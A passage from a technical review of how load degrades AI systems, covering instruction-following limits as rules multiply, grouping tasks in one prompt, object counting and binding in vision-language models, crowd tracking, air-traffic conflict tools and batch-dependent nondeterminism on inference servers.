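Vasileva then tested whether particular constraints interfere with each other. For each pair, she measured how strongly their failures were correlated, where 0 means no link and 1 means they always occur together. The average was 0.067, so the failures were almost independent. Some of the remaining correlation arises because constraints share features. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

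Each constraint was still less likely to be met when the prompt contained more of them. The average success rate per constraint followed the formula 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), where *k* is the number of constraints, so each added constraint cut the rate by about 8% of its previous value.

Failures clustered more in some models than in others. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual constraints but met all of them in only 12.4% of its answers, as one would expect if its failures were scattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of individual constraints and met all of them in 39.4% of its answers, so its failures must often have occurred together. It used the required answer markers in only 47% of its responses. In the rest, stray reasoning text may have been counted as part of the answer and broken many constraints at once.

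### The word-replacement test

When every rule applies to the same text, a new rule can make the others harder to follow. Kutomanov designed a test that avoids this by using rules that can't affect one another:

1. A program draws pairs of words from a list of 2,220 short nouns and turns each pair into a rule, such as "replace *lake* with *stone*".
2. It builds a meaningless text from the words that need replacing and some that don't. Each word appears equally often, in random order. The replacement words never appear in the original text, so one rule can't trigger another.
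3. The model has to copy the text, make every replacement and change nothing else.
4. A second program compares the answer with the correct text, line by line. Each place where a word needs replacing counts as one trial, which the model gets right or wrong.
5. A statistical model estimates how the chance of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the length of the text, the share of words that need replacing and the position of each word and rule.
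6. The load limit is the number of rules at which that chance falls to a chosen level, with the other kinds of load at their lowest.

In one published example, the prompt gives a 20-word text and two rules, to replace "james" with "hang" and "reign" with "steal". Each word to be replaced appears five times, so the request gives ten trials.

Kutomanov sent 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini and obtained 642,430 trials, about 217 per request. These trials put the model's limit at 37 to 38 rules for a 95% success rate. That limit is weak evidence about current models because GPT-4o mini is old. Kutomanov's contribution is the method, which measures the limit as a number of rules, with an uncertainty, and needs no human or AI judge. However, the rules are artificial word swaps, and a model that can apply 37 of them may not be able to follow 37 rules of a company's refund policy.

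### Three kinds of error

The first version of the test checked only the words that needed replacing, so it missed changes to words that no rule covered. Another researcher, Dipankar Sarkar, used Kutomanov's published data to look for these changes in the 38% of answers in which every line had the right number of words. In those answers, the model made such changes more often than it missed a required replacement. In 66% of the answers with such changes, every required replacement was correct, so the original scoring had found no error in them.

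Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, therefore separated three kinds of error:

- **Losing the place.** The model skips part of the text, repeats it or returns to lines it has already copied.
- **Applying a rule wrongly.** The model is at the right place but doesn't make the correct replacement.
- **Misfiring.** The model changes a word that no rule covers, usually to a replacement word that belongs to one of the rules.

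Kutomanov cites studies that found similar errors in practical work. When GPT-4o translated programs between programming languages, it left out substantial parts of 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and 47.4% of those with about 700 lines. In another study, GPT-5.5 correctly repaired 82.3% of faulty programs but made more than four times as many unnecessary edits as Claude Opus 4.7. An instruction to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary edits by about a third on average across the models. A deployer who checks only for the requested changes will miss these extra edits, but comparing the whole output with the original would reveal them.

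The follow-up tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia and found limits between 10 and 36 rules at a 50% success rate. The earlier figures used a 95% success rate, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, but the new results still cast doubt on the earlier estimate for GPT-4o mini, which is one of the seven. Its limit at 50% should be higher than the 37 to 38 rules originally estimated at 95%, yet the follow-up found a limit of at most 36. The new analysis accounts for how the spread in difficulty between requests changes with the load. The earlier limit therefore depended partly on the statistical model, and deployers shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of GPT-4o mini.

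### Several tasks in one prompt

Using separate tasks is another way to keep items from changing each other's difficulty. Li and colleagues put 3, 6, 10 or 20 tasks that the model had reliably solved alone in each prompt, without changing their wording. They measured single-task performance with new attempts, so that tasks the model had earlier solved by luck wouldn't distort the comparison.

Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set. All seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) also lost accuracy. Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window, so length doesn't explain the drop.

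The loss depended on the kind of task. Li and colleagues found no such drop on two sets of questions that need little reasoning. On one of them, StrategyQA, putting six random questions in a prompt raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average.

The researchers then measured how much reasoning the open-weight models wrote for each task. They labelled the tasks in the prompt and used the labels to find the matching parts of the reasoning. If *T*(*k*) is the number of reasoning tokens a task gets when *k* tasks share a prompt, the share of its original reasoning that it keeps is roughly

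*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *k*^*m*

The median value of *m* across all models and sets of tasks was −0.54. For ten tasks, the formula gives 10^(−0.54) ≈ 0.29, so the model writes about 29% as much reasoning per task as it would for a single task, or about 2.9 times as much in total.

The newest open-weight model in the study, Qwen3.8 27B, cut its reasoning much less, with a median *m* of −0.15. The formula gives these shares for each number of tasks:

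| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning kept per task, *m* = −0.54 | Reasoning kept per task, *m* = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 85% |
| 6 | 38% | 76% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 20% | 64% |

The detailed analysis covered only open-weight models, so this calculation excludes Opus 5. Its total output per task fell by 18% when six random tasks shared a prompt, compared with an average of 61% for all eight models. This suggests that Opus 5 also cuts its reasoning less than the older models do, but total output includes answers as well as reasoning, so it is only a rough guide.

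### Why some tasks are fragile

The models cut their reasoning by about the same proportion on every task, but a cut that leaves enough reasoning for one task can leave too little for another. For example, a model might write 1,000 tokens of reasoning for an easy task that needs only 200, and 8,000 for a hard task that needs 5,000. With ten tasks in the prompt, it writes about 290 tokens for the easy task and 2,300 for the hard one, so only the hard task gets less than it needs. Li and colleagues call tasks that fail this way *fragile*.

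To test this explanation, the researchers gave models a single task and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached when the task was grouped with others. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, most sharply on tasks that normally need long reasoning. The cut-off caused a larger drop than grouping did, probably because a model that is stopped suddenly can't plan a shorter solution. The experiment supports the idea that short reasoning causes the errors, but it doesn't explain why models shorten their reasoning.

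Training affects how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning gets shorter. Li and colleagues compared versions of one open-weight model, OLMo 3 7B, from three training stages. All three versions shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the one from the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lost much less accuracy.

For a given model, mostly the same tasks failed in groups of different sizes, and the correlation between the accuracy drops was 0.81. Between models, the correlation was only 0.24. A deployer can therefore learn which tasks are fragile for one model, but has to repeat the measurements after switching to another.

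### Accumulated errors or harm to each item

GPT-4o's results in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) show how to separate the effect of having more instructions to get wrong from the effect of following each one less reliably. According to Kutomanov's review, the model followed 94% of instructions when given one and 85% when given ten. It followed all ten in 21% of its answers. If its success rate on each instruction had stayed at 94% and errors had been independent, it would have followed all ten 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). At 85%, the predicted rate is 20%, close to the measured 21%. By this calculation, the larger number of instructions explains the fall from 94% to 54%, and the lower success rate on each instruction explains most of the rest.

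The split is only approximate because the instructions differed in difficulty. When given a single instruction, GPT-4o wrote an exact number of characters 62% of the time and avoided commas every time. For ten instructions of typical difficulty from the paper's list, the independent-errors baseline would be about 34%, so less of the failure would be attributable to load.

Eliav's results for Claude Sonnet 5 are much harder to explain by accumulation alone. When given ten rules, the model followed all of them in 93.8% of essays. If each further block of ten rules were equally hard and caused errors independently, the model would have followed all 20 rules in 88% of essays, all 40 in 77% and all 80 in 60%. The measured rates were 75%, 24% and zero. The added rules were mostly easier than the original ten, so the rates expected from accumulation alone should be even higher.

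Eliav found the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five rules that appeared in every prompt. Accumulation can't explain that, because the number of rules counted stayed the same. But the task may have become harder, since a model has to fit more required words into a short essay and still meet the word-count range. The results therefore don't show how much of the harm comes from the number of rules and how much from the difficulty of meeting them together.

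The experiment by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence that load harms performance on each item, because the tasks were independent and the success rate per task fell on most task sets.

Grouping questions in one prompt may reduce accuracy only slightly in practice when the model is strong and the groups are small. On the full set of science questions, including those it couldn't solve reliably, Opus 5 scored 89.5% when given one question at a time and 88.7% when given random groups of six.

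### Splitting, grouping and repeating

Where load causes the errors, smaller batches should help. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. The best model fully obeyed fewer than 30% of the instructions, and the paper suggests dividing such work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions. This is easiest when the tasks are separate, as in the hospital experiment by Klang and colleagues. It is harder when all the rules apply to one document, because a model can't write the right number of paragraphs in one call and the right number of words in another.

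Separate calls also cost more, because models often write more reasoning for an easy task than it needs. Li and colleagues therefore grouped tasks by fragility:

1. They ran each task alone and in groups of several sizes to measure how much accuracy it lost.
2. They gave each task a maximum group size that kept the expected average loss to around half a percentage point. Robust tasks could go into groups of up to 20, and the most fragile ones ran alone.
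3. They combined the tasks into as few prompts as these limits allowed.

On average across seven sets of tasks, grouping tasks this way used 43% fewer tokens than running each task alone, with no loss of accuracy. On the science questions, Opus 5 used 24% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy, while random groups of six used 18% fewer tokens and lost 0.9 points. For AIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, nearly every task had to run alone.

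The method depends on knowing which tasks are fragile, and measuring that takes many extra runs. A simple program trained to predict fragility from a task's wording saved 31% of tokens on average with little loss of accuracy, but for Opus 5 it saved almost nothing and accuracy fell by 2 points. Grouping therefore looks most useful for a deployer who runs the same kinds of task many times and can measure their fragility in advance.

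When rules can't be split up, checks and retries help a little. In Vasileva's experiment, asking the model to plan before writing did not change the number of constraints it could handle. Letting it correct its own answer, or choosing the best of five attempts, raised that number by one or two.

Repeating instructions can help when they are scattered through a conversation. Kutomanov describes a test in which three older models received up to six lasting requirements over 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the compliance rate by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Evidently, the models had failed in part because they did not find or use the earlier instructions.

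A deployer who checks compliance automatically should use ordinary programs where possible, because AI judges can pass too many answers. In the GPT-4o experiment, an AI judge passed 65.7% of the answers to prompts with ten instructions, but only 21.3% followed all ten when checked by a program.

### Agents with several jobs

An agent can also have more than one job at a time, for example when a user interrupts a software repair to ask for a different one. Kutomanov reviews a few recent experiments that come close to this situation. In Switch-SWE, agents had to switch between unfinished software tasks, which lowered the share of main tasks they solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Two models scored almost the same without switching, so a test with one job at a time would not have revealed how differently switching affected them. GLM-5.3 fell from 49.0% to 43.0%, and Kimi K3 from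 48.0% to 34.5%.

The way a user assigns work can affect an agent's performance even when the amount of work stays the same. In another study, Jiang and colleagues took command-line tasks that an agent performs step by step and merged the requirements of all the steps into one instruction. Agents then failed to finish nine of 25 tasks within the original turn limit. They might have succeeded with more turns, so the result shows a loss of efficiency more clearly than a loss of ability.

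Long-running agents may also follow some kinds of rules better than others. Gamage tested whether Mistral Large 3 kept following the rules in its system prompt during a conversation. By the sixteenth turn it obeyed 33% of the prohibitions, down from 73% at the fifth, but it still carried out every required action. An operator who checked only the required actions would have missed the violations.

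Li and colleagues recommend assigning reasoning-heavy steps to separate agents that start with an empty context. Their experiments used independent questions of the same type, so they didn't test this on agents whose jobs share files or depend on one another. Separate agents would also need some way to receive the facts and rules each job requires, since an agent can't follow a rule it wasn't given.

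## Experiments with crowded scenes and dense traffic

A photograph of fifty apples takes up no more of a model's context window than a photograph of five at the same resolution. Researchers can therefore put more objects in an image without changing the length of the input or the question.

### Counting objects

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested counting in nine vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They began with black dots on a white background and estimated the largest number of dots each model could count exactly at least 80% of the time. This load limit was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the estimates are rough. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5 runs from 6 to 50.

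Photographs were much harder. These are the shares of exact answers for six of the models, by the number of objects in the photograph:

| Model | 8–15 objects | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 75% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 70% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 27.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% |
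| Grok 4.20 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% |

Each score comes from only 20 or 40 photographs, so small differences between scores mean little. Models with a reasoning effort setting ran at low effort and might do better at a higher one.

A limit measured on dots doesn't carry over to photographs. Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly counted nearly all the arrays of up to 60 dots, but only a third of the photographs with 41 to 60 objects. Objects in photographs overlap, vary in size and blend into their surroundings. Patterns alone can make counting less accurate. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports larger errors when the objects or the background had stripes or checks.

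With 61 to 80 objects to count, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 5.5 on average and GPT-5 mini by 18.3. An error of five or six might not matter to someone estimating the size of a flock, but it would matter to a nurse checking that no surgical instrument is missing.

Beyond their limits, the models mostly undercounted. To find out why, Jia and colleagues let them place numbered marks on the objects and compared the marks with the correct positions. In the photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 28.7% of the objects but marked only 1.8% twice. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked 24 of 25 apples and answered "24". This is a silent failure, because an operator can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong.

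Dividing a task into parts often helps with text but can reduce accuracy with images. When the researchers cut each photograph into four overlapping tiles and had Flash-Lite count them separately, its share of exact answers fell from 20.5% to 3%. The model counted objects twice when the cuts ran through them, and it also reported objects in empty tiles. On the dot pictures, however, the same method raised its score from 53% to 64%.

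### Crowding or lack of practice

A model can fail at high counts because it was never trained on them. To test this, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small model and trained it to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones and got every picture with 50 or more wrong.

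The model still perceived the stones. A simple detector that the researchers applied to its internal representation of the picture found the right number even with 120 stones. The model could also often tell whether a picture of 75 stones matched a list of 75 characters, but it couldn't turn an unfamiliar visual quantity into a number. A gap in training caused this failure, although it looks like a load limit. The researchers found a similar gap between perceiving a quantity and giving its number in Qwen3-VL-32B, although that model also made some errors in perceiving the stones.

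Training a model to count one object at a time can help. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an open-weight model on pictures with up to 10 objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The version that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts, while the version that first wrote down each object's coordinates continued to do well. Jia and colleagues provided marking tools without any training, and these rarely improved accuracy, so a model apparently has to be trained to point before pointing helps it count.

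### The binding problem

Suppose a model is shown a red circle and a blue square but reports a blue circle and a red square. It has recognised both colours and both shapes but paired them wrongly. The binding problem is the difficulty of assigning each feature to the right object when there are several objects at once. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, attribute it to interference: a model uses the same internal resources to represent different objects, so their features can get mixed up.

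Researchers tested four models on visual search. In the easy version, the models looked for a green circle among red circles, and all four found it however many circles there were. In the hard version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape was enough by itself to identify the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the researchers added more, up to about 50. The number of objects rose in both versions, so it can't be the whole explanation. Haputhanthri and colleagues later found that a model's attention went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a colour or shape with the target.

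Newer models can mostly do this kind of search, at least in simple pictures. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%. Half the pictures contained a red T, so a model could score 50% by always answering "no", and nearly all the errors were missed targets. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 98%. Each made one error in 50 pictures, so their true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to almost 100%.

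Load can also add work without adding many errors. When GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls and no T was present, it used about 80 reasoning tokens for four letters and 422 for 32 letters. Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters and made no mistakes, so the extra work depends on the model. Both models also counted one to four Ts among up to 32 letters almost perfectly, which suggests that clutter does little harm when there are few objects to count.

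Binding errors remain in photographs of similar objects. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of three to six objects of the same kind, with questions such as what colour the leftmost car was. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the answer for another object in the group 5.8% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-Plus 9.3%. The other object was an immediate neighbour in 78% and 85% of these cases, respectively. Chance alone would produce about 60%, because most groups had only three objects, so the preference for neighbours is real but smaller than it looks. These overall rates don't show whether binding errors become more common in larger groups.

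### Missed and swapped people in crowds

Software that follows people in video usually combines a detector, which draws a box around each person in each frame, with a tracker, which links the boxes over time and gives each person an identity number. Both can fail when people overlap. The detector may miss a person hidden behind someone else, and that person may get a new number on reappearing. The tracker may also start following the wrong person. *SAMIDARE* (2026) describes how this happens in sports video. While two players overlap, the tracker adds features of the player in front to its stored description of the player behind, and then confuses the two when they separate. Newer trackers reduce such swaps, but *SAMOFT* (2026) lists tracking people who are completely hidden for long periods as an unsolved problem.

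Overall scores can hide the harm crowding does. The tracker in *GateMOT* (2026) scored 63.3 on MOT17, a set of street videos, and 62.8 on MOT20, a set with extremely dense crowds. These are HOTA scores, which have a maximum of 100 and combine finding people with keeping track of who is who. The two sets differ in more than crowding, and an average can include many people in plain view.

He, Yu and Wong (2026), in *GateTrace*, looked behind the average. Using MOT20, they checked whether trackers noticed each person who crossed a virtual line, and grouped the crossings by how much of the person was visible. They developed the test on two videos and repeated it on two more:

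| Tracker | First videos, under 25% visible | First videos, at least 75% visible | Later videos, under 25% visible | Later videos, at least 75% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SORT | 39% | 98% | 19% | 93% |
| ByteTrack | 46% | 98% | 33% | 95% |
| BoT-SORT | 47% | 99% | 32% | 95% |
| BASE | 63–64% | over 99% | 78% | 99% |

BASE had the advantage that its developers had tuned it on MOT20 and that it could use later frames to fill gaps, which a live system can't do. Because the table groups results by visibility, it shows the effect of overlap but not how performance changes with the number of people present.

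Most of the losses came from errors in the boxes. A fifth system, which the researchers had tuned, detected 99 of the 180 least visible crossings in the first videos, and 173 when they gave it the correct boxes. Loosening the rules for accepting a crossing helped much less. For BASE, it recovered few of the missed crossings and cut the share of reports that were correct from about 96% to 77%.

The researchers had started this work after noticing missed crossings at a football stadium. There, their own tuned version of the system recorded 80% of crossings by clearly visible people and 29% of those by people who were mostly hidden. The figures on the first MOT20 videos were 98% and 55%, even though the stadium test was more lenient and didn't check whether the system had identified the right person. Good results on a public test set were therefore a poor guide to performance at this site.

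When the system misses a crossing, the organiser sees a total that is too low, with no sign of an error. The shortfall is likely to be largest when people are packed most tightly.

### Conflicts between aircraft

In air traffic control, a conflict is a situation in which two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules allow. Each of *n* aircraft can form a pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

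*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Doubling the number of aircraft roughly quadruples the number of pairs a system has to check. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780.

Most pairs never come near each other, because aircraft fly at different heights and on different routes. But if each pair had a 1% chance of conflict, there would be 0.45 conflicts on average with 10 aircraft and 1.9 with 20. Solving one conflict can also create another, since an aircraft that turns away from one neighbour may fly towards a second. The formula is a reason to expect trouble as traffic grows, but it can't be used to predict the density at which a particular system will fail.

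A simulation can test the effect of load by changing only the number of aircraft. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) does this for small electric aircraft, increasing density until the sector is almost full. It measures the extra energy aircraft use to avoid conflicts, but researchers could use the same design to plot how safety changes with load.

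The results for AI systems are far from enough to draw such a curve. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) describes an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulation with about 36 aircraft. An agent that does well in that traffic may do worse with 60 aircraft, and only a test at both levels would show this. In *AirTrafficGen* (2025), language models write traffic scenarios for simulators. With 30 aircraft, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in one published example and failed in another. Two selected examples can't establish a success rate, and writing a scenario is a different task from keeping aircraft apart.

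Calculation time can also limit how well a system handles dense traffic. *Cluster & Disperse* (2025) reviews earlier conflict-resolution algorithms, including one that took about 130 seconds to find a solution for 35 aircraft in a very dense sector. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers about 16 nautical miles in that time, so a correct solution could arrive too late unless the system starts calculating well before the conflict.

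Even a complete load curve from a simulator would cover only the traffic and disturbances that the simulator's designers included. Real pilots may mishear an instruction or be unable to follow it, storms close routes, and position data can be late or missing. These problems may coincide with heavy traffic, when controllers have the least time to deal with them. A deployer therefore can't infer from a simulated success rate how often the system will fail in a real control centre, or whether the staff will notice in time.

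### The FAA's SMART system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an AI system called SMART to manage congestion. It combines about 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate crowded airspace and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA introduced SMART over Washington, DC, on September 21, 2026, and in November extended it to the airspace of all 22 US en route centers, which handle flights between airports. Members of Congress had raised concerns about testing and oversight, and *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington rollout.

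SMART recommends changes to routes and schedules rather than keeping pairs of aircraft apart, so the number of pairs doesn't directly measure its load. A better measure might be the number of flights or weather disruptions it has to plan around at once.

According to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by mid-November, only three or four a day. On average, the new routes were 10 minutes shorter and used almost 80 gallons less fuel, but these averages don't separate quiet hours from busy ones. It is unclear whether the FAA has published a density limit for SMART. Without one, a traffic manager can't tell from these figures whether the advice is as good on a stormy day with full airspace as on a calm one.

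## Tests and observations of busy servers

The sender of a request controls its length, its instructions and the objects in any picture it includes. On a shared server, load also comes from other users' requests, which can affect both the speed and the wording of an answer.

### Why servers group requests

A language model processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip fetches the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. One fetch can serve many requests, so servers process requests in batches. The batch can change after each token, as new requests join and finished ones leave.

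For each request, the server also stores intermediate results for every token so far, which engineers call the KV cache. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* gives the speeds at which the company runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, when it stores these results with 16 bits per number or with 8. Dividing the total speed by the number of requests gives the speed for each user:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, 16-bit cache | Per request | Tokens per second, 8-bit cache | Per request |
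|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 137 | 125 | 125 |
| 8 | 731 | 91 | 689 | 86 |
| 16 | 1,106 | 69 | 1,028 | 64 |
| 32 | 1,558 | 49 | 1,489 | 47 |
| 64 | out of memory | – | 2,192 | 34 |

With 32 concurrent requests, the server produces tokens 11 times as fast as with one, but each user receives them at only about a third of the speed. This slowdown is the most predictable effect of concurrency, and users can see it.

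### How other people's requests change an answer

The effect on the wording of an answer comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Chips do this in binary, but a computer that keeps three decimal digits shows the problem:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

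In floating-point arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), although the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. A 32-bit format gives about 1.0043 in either order.

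The size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that has to add four numbers for each request. With only one request, part of the chip would be idle, so it splits the sum between two processing units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, both units are busy, so each adds all four numbers of a request in order: *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. If the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, a computer that rounds to three significant digits gets 1,010 when the request is processed alone and 1,000 when it is processed with three others.

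In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab reports that he repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. He argues against the explanation many engineers had for varying answers, which was that a chip's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. A server would also give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't arrange that because the set depends on what other users send. Those requests affect only the size and shape of the calculation, and their words don't leak into the user's answer.

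A tiny numerical difference can change which token a model chooses when two candidates are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues published the probabilities at a point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and in the other it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Both runs used a temperature of 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, so the first continued with "know" and the second with "have". The answers then grew more different because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

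Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far token probabilities moved in four models, each small enough for one chip, with batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 requests. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Long answers contain more points at which two tokens can be close in probability, so they are more likely to change than short ones.

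### Laboratory measurements

Horace He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent the same requests at six per second to see whether load changed the answers. In most cases the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. Once an answer differed in one token, it usually differed in almost every later token.

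Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four small models at temperature 0 under 12 conditions, which combined three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), two types of chip and two chip counts (two and four). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 conditions, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems and MATH500 a set of 500 easier ones. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits.

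| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models reason at length before they answer, and their scores on AIME moved more. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the figure of 9.15 corresponds to fewer than three problems. On the larger test, the same model's score moved by about 1 point. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because the chips changed too. The clearest result is that nearly all the variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits.

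### Answers that vary and answers that get worse

None of these experiments shows that accuracy falls as the batch grows. Rounding can raise the probability of the right token as easily as it can lower it. A model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly on both a quiet server and a busy one, but miss five questions on the busy server that it got right on the quiet one. In that case, load would not have made errors more likely.

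The variation still matters to anyone who has to explain a particular mistake. Suppose the emergency service's assistant gives a report the wrong priority during a busy hour. An investigator who resubmits the report at night may get the right priority and may wrongly conclude that the operator misread the screen. A test that passed in the morning can also fail in the afternoon, although nobody has changed the model or the prompt.

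### The cost of getting the same answer every time

Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant computation, in which the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the batch-invariant mode always produced one.

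Batch-invariant processing is slower because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In Horace He's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Gond and colleagues found that a single user can cause this slowdown for everyone else. Ten ordinary requests ran at a combined 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request instead needed a reproducible answer, SGLang switched the whole batch to the batch-invariant method, and the total fell to about 415, a drop of 56%.

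SGLang's method causes that drop, and Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 to avoid it. LLM-42 writes tokens at full speed and then recalculates the latest ones in a batch of fixed size. If the two versions match, it releases the tokens to the user; otherwise, it goes back to the last match and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need a reproducible answer, and for more than half of those it never has to go back.

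Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch the same size at all times. Their system, CORUN, reads each prompt separately. While it writes the answers, it fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries, so the chip always processes 256 requests. For a batch of 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with the standard method, 88.4 with the batch-invariant method and 32.6 with CORUN. Across their tests, CORUN handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant method. CORUN is inefficient when few people are using the server, because most of the work then goes into dummy entries. With one real request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than the batch-invariant method.

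More digits would also help, as the 32-bit results suggest, but Fu and colleagues note that storing a model in 32 bits doubles the memory it needs. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

Making answers reproducible leaves a deployer with less spare capacity. In the worst case Zhao and colleagues measured, the batch-invariant method cut a server's output by 74%, so the deployer would need almost four times as many servers for the same traffic. A deployer who switches it on without adding servers will reach overload sooner. According to Gond and colleagues, this loss of output may be why engineers use reproducible modes mainly for debugging and checking, and seldom for live services.

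### What providers do when a server is full

When requests arrive faster than a server can take them, the simplest response is to make them wait. Waiting times rise slowly at first and then very fast. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and one server handles them in turn, the average time from arrival to answer is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of requests the server can answer per minute and *λ* is the number that arrive. If the server can answer ten a minute, the average time is 12 seconds when five arrive, one minute when nine arrive and ten minutes when 9.9 arrive. AI servers handle many requests at once, so their figures differ, but they too can go from comfortable to overloaded after a small rise in traffic. (So can a team of people who answer requests for help.)

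Memory often limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Cloudflare's server with the 16-bit cache had no room for a 33rd request. A server can also run out of memory for requests it has already accepted, because each one needs more as its answer grows. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another program for running models, compares two ways of dealing with this: interrupting a request to free its memory, or moving some of the stored data to the computer's slower main memory. If the software works correctly, both take time but don't affect the quality of the answer.

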